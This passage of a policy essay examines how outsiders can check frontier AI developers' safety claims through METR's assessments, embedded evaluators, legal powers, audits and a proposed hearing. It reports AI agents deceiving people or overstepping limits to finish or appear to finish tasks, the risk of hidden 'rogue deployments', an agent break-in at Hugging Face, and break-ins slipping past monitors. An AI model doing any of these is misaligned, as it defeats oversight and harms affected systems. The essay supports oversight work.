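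METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its deployment. Testing a model is different from checking the developer's argument about it, but the evaluation shows that a company can give outsiders access before release.

It is also unclear whether reviews become more common as the danger grows. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outside reviewers later agreed with Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risks from another model, Mythos 5.1, but warned in *Review of the CB risk determination* that the same level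 of evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

### An independent assessment of four companies

METR also tried starting from its own question, and in early 2026 it asked whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

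METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it combined benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges. Agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were weaker at strategy and stealth. To assess motive, it collected incidents from company reports and its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

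The reviewers concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. They expected this to change within months as the agents improved.

This finding is compatible with the "very low" risk in METR's review of Opus 4.6, though it sounds more alarming. A few unauthorised agents that the company can find and switch off would be a serious failure but not a catastrophe. The findings differ mostly because Anthropic had asked whether one model might contribute to a disaster, while METR asked what the agents at four companies could get away with. A reviewer who looked only at Anthropic's report would have had no reason to examine Meta.

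The wider scope also solves part of the timing problem. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. METR therefore considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its launch.

The companies had considerable influence over the final report, although they could not veto it, as Anthropic could the 2026 reviews. Each could remove its own confidential information, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without the public being told, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its results. METR also admitted that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly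 defensible nor very relevant.

Those are real weaknesses, and METR deserves credit for publishing them. The easiest to fix seems to be that companies can leave unannounced. They could agree at the start that METR will name every company that joins or leaves. Similarly, a reactor company's application stays on the public record even if the company withdraws it.

In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research considered only full automation, when AI might speed up research dangerously long before that. In its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according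 to the findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These findings show that METR's objection was about a real effect, though not that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, since later models produced much of the speed-up.

Scripps News reported that the assessment drew on interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. But Anthropic could redact anything, and it redacted heavily. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too.

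That is a better reason than embarrassment, and it may be correct, but the public is still in a weaker position than a year earlier. In 2025, METR could identify a couple of redactions that mattered to its assessment and explain what they concerned. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

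## What outsiders can demand of AI developers

Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence, and METR could tell readers this only because it had the right to. METR could also disclose whether a finding depended on the missing text, under terms described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they were meant to keep secret. An ordinary reader cannot ask Anthropic for any of it.

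The outside researcher who doubts the break-in monitor also has no right to see the records of the 300 staged break-ins, spend an hour with the employees who wrote them, or try some break-ins of her own. Others might get this access because the developer invites them in, they have a contract, or the law forces the developer to answer.

### Access by invitation

A developer that invites reviewers chooses them and their question, and it can stop answering at any time. Government testers mostly depend on invitations too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's work with American and British officials as voluntary. That work began as consultations and grew into access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. An invitation can therefore give testers access well before release, which most legal powers cannot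 do.

But nobody has to issue one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, noted that Anthropic's assessment of the model relied largely on subjective evidence. The reviewers could recommend, but not require, that an independent assessor see all the non-public data and get answers to follow-up questions.

### Access by contract

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

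Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was removed.

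The independent evaluators working inside Anthropic have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture, though *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic may share architecture case by case. Anthropic likens the evaluators to examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is a bit generous, because a bank cannot choose its examiners.

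OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside a model.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged documents or, usually, model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
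| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees whom OpenAI authorises | Redactions; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | That run only, though a wider study of OpenAI's monitors may follow | Redactions |
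| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, over six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests and records | Redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without much detail | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had proposed a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave but got a single training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall well short of what Altman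 had promised.

The limits on talking to staff seem the most damaging. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet.

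Suppose an engineer at the company with the monitor knows of a break-in that the monitor missed and nobody logged. Under terms like Apollo's, she could not raise it privately unless the company had approved her as a contact. Even then, Apollo could publish what she said only if the company confirmed it in writing or Apollo proved it some other way. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A company has a fair interest in stopping a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it could get the same protection by publishing a reply instead. Employees would then have one less reason to keep quiet.

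Other terms are better. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will see any bad news about internal models, though the public won't.

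OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles that *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September. A delay makes sense when the problem is a security hole that attackers could use. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company relied on weak evidence for a safety claim, because the company cannot fix that afterwards.

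Large customers could also write access into their contracts. A bank that plans to run the AI agent on its computers could refuse to buy it until an auditor of the bank's choice has attacked the monitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments also include audits in their purchasing rules, with stricter demands for uses such as health and defence. Such contract terms give the customer influence before a sale, but they would not help the researcher or the bank's own customers, who are not parties to the contract.

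### Access by legal compulsion

Even without an agreement, the European Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to request a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check that the developer is complying. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses or sends misleading answers.

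The Commission chooses the questions, and the developer cannot redact its answers. But officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may never see those answers. These powers may also be limited before release, because the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market, although the duty to notify the Commission can start earlier.

The researcher cannot make the Commission act. A company that builds products on the model has a right to file a complaint, and an official panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. She could try to persuade either of them to do so.

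The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun using its consumer protection powers to seek information from AI developers. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

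The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices. If the developer advertised that its monitor catches every break-in while its engineers knew of one that got through, the FTC could demand their messages and question them under oath. It could do this before the next model's release if the messages were relevant to its investigation, but it has no power to license that model. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company won't comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency decides whether to pursue it and generally keeps what it collects confidential.

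A lawsuit is the only one of these routes that a private person can start alone. Once a case gets past early motions to dismiss, each side can demand documents and take depositions. For example, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The developer can withhold privileged material and ask for a protective order, but a judge settles disputes over both.

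But a federal court would almost certainly dismiss the researcher's case because she has suffered no injury. The owner of a computer that the agent broke into could sue, even if the developer used the model only internally, but by then the monitor would have failed.

State officials can sue without waiting for a private victim to do so. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers should be able to question employees whom OpenAI would never have put on an assessor's interview list.

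### Auditing as a regular duty

Brundage and colleagues propose something between a friendly visit and a lawsuit. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify:

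| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to versions of one system, some internal information | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Deeper access to several systems, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Expected in the first half of 2026, with more investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, power to examine anything of concern | Not yet feasible |
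| 4, very high | Continuous | A full picture of systems, hardware and management, enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. By these definitions, Transluce's six weeks look like level 1 with some level 2 documents. METR's place inside Anthropic is probably closer to level 2.

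Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. If the developer staged 320 break-ins and deleted the 20 the monitor missed, a level 1 auditor would probably see a perfect record. The lower levels are still useful, because the errors METR has found in Anthropic's reports so far look like honest mistakes.

Under the proposal, auditors must also look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. The monitor might work well on the product that customers buy, while employees run a stronger model without it. Or the company might make the monitor less sensitive a week after the audit because it raises too many false alarms. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

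A more modest option is a third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) set out choices about who does the review, what they can read, how they judge compliance, what they publish, when they do it and how the findings affect decisions. They describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each choice. A minimalist review might establish that the company tested its monitor before release, as its framework requires, but it would not show that 300 staged break-ins were enough. It would still cover whether the company follows its framework, which OpenAI's four assessors are leaving out.

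### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment, but it uses free access from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as its evaluations (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Transluce is accepting payment from OpenAI only to cover computing, equipment and a place to work.

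Others have closer ties. Anthropic also uses Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm and commercial partner of Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

An unpaid evaluator can still be too reluctant to criticize developers, because they choose whom to invite back. Donations also may not cover regular audits of every leading company. But if the developers pay for the audits, an auditor with five clients could lose a fifth of its income by annoying one of them.

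*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on this problem from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

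The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the central fund mattered by itself. Measuring smoke again is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model. But the basic design would still apply to AI. Developers could pay into a fund, an independent body could assign each of them an auditor, and a second team could repeat a few of the tests, such as 50 of the staged break-ins.

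Brundage and colleagues suggest part of this. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from more auditing, but these proposals would restrict auditors as well as developers.

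### Testing the idea of an AI hearing

Audits still leave the outside researcher without a say. A hearing could give her one, but no government holds hearings on AI safety cases. The hearing described below is hypothetical. Its rules on specific objections and protective orders come from the NRC, and its open reporting of redactions comes from METR's agreements. The deadlines, the panel and its powers are invented.

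The developer publishes its safety case for the monitor 45 days before it wants to release the model. Outsiders have ten days to object. A panel of three independent experts admits the objections that could change the conclusion, and the developer gives the challengers the relevant records in confidence. After two weeks of analysis, the panel and the challengers question the people who wrote the case. The panel then publishes a decision with reasons. The developer has the burden of persuasion. Each step relies on a premise that might be false.

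Published safety cases only partly give outsiders enough to argue about today. According to KSL, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". By that assessment, a challenger who had only the public version would have been arguing against an understated account. A neutral party would need to compare the two versions before the hearing, and the public one would have to state basic facts, such as that employees wrote all 300 staged break-ins.

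**Outsiders can find errors that the developer missed.** The evidence is fairly good. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company, yet they found a serious counterexample to one of the case's premises. They were specialists, however, and an open call would also attract people with nothing specific to say. The panel could screen out such people with a test like the NRC's for contentions, but relax it for the researcher. She cannot use an unreleased model, so naming an important untested assumption should be enough if only the developer has the data to check it.

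METR's team at Anthropic suggests that the developer can safely share its secrets with a few people, at least those it has chosen and vetted. It might trust a stranger less. The panel could give the researcher the records under a protective order, or let a vetted expert run tests for her if she fails a security check.

Suppose the expert stages 60 new break-ins that the researcher designed, and the monitor misses three. A monitor that missed only 1% of such attempts would miss three or more out of 60 only about 2% of the time. The developer's 300 successes would then be weak evidence of how the monitor handles attempts that the developer's staff had not thought of.

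**Questioning the authors brings out information that documents don't.** METR learned only by asking for details that Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong. That exchange was in writing, so it supports asking follow-up questions more than asking them live. The emergency cooling hearings are better evidence for live questions, particularly about disagreement among colleagues. A hearing could handle the data through written questions and reserve one day for questioning the authors live. The panel should choose the witnesses, and the developer should not be able to hold back an answer by declining to confirm it.

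**Somebody can make a binding decision.** This premise is the furthest from being true. No panel has the power to hold up a release, and without that power a panel could only embarrass the developer. Even that might do some good, as the votes of drug advisory committees sometimes do. A panel with the power to decide could also choose something between full release and none. If the three misses left it unsure about the monitor, it could allow the agent on customers' computers only if a person approved each connection to another system, until the developer had run more tests.

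### Objections to a hearing

A 45-day hearing makes sense only when a model crosses a new danger threshold or relies on a safeguard that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions. Requiring one for every major release would take too much time. A developer that releases a major model every three months would spend about half its time in hearings, and most of them would go over the same ground. Limiting hearings to those two cases might mean one a year for each leading developer. A hearing could also fit inside Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. That would be late for a model that employees had been using for months, so a law could instead require the hearing before wide internal use.

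Publishing a transcript that explained how three break-ins got past the monitor would help attackers, and future models might learn from it too. The panel could hear that explanation in private and publish only the number of misses until the developer had fixed the problem. Commercial secrets are harder to handle. A hearing about what was speeding up Anthropic's research would run into the same problem as METR's redacted report. A hearing about the monitor would be easier, because competitors would learn very little from the miss rate about how to train a better model. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to choose the subjects of hearings carefully, but not to rule out hearings altogether.

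The shortage of experts is harder to deal with. METR is already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and a hearing would need capable people on the panel, among the challengers and at the developer. Some of them would have to stop doing evaluations, which may be more useful than arguing about evaluations at a hearing. AI agents can help with the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators had trouble relying on theirs. Payment from a common fund would attract more people over time. For the next year or two, it probably makes sense to try one or two hearings, each limited to a couple of objections, and see whether they reveal anything that an embedded team had missed.

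Rivals might also abuse the procedure. A competitor could pay for objections just to delay a launch, or send an engineer to read the confidential files. But rivals can already use the courts. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, sued OpenAI, and his lawyers questioned its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, under oath about a 52-page memo he had written for board members on Sam Altman's conduct. The memo was of public interest, whatever Musk's motives were. A hearing could limit the damage better than a lawsuit can, because its deadline would stay fixed however many objections came in. Challengers would have to disclose who pays them, and anyone working for a competitor could submit an objection but not see the records. The developer would still have to answer a rival's objection, for example that its own staff had written every staged break-in.
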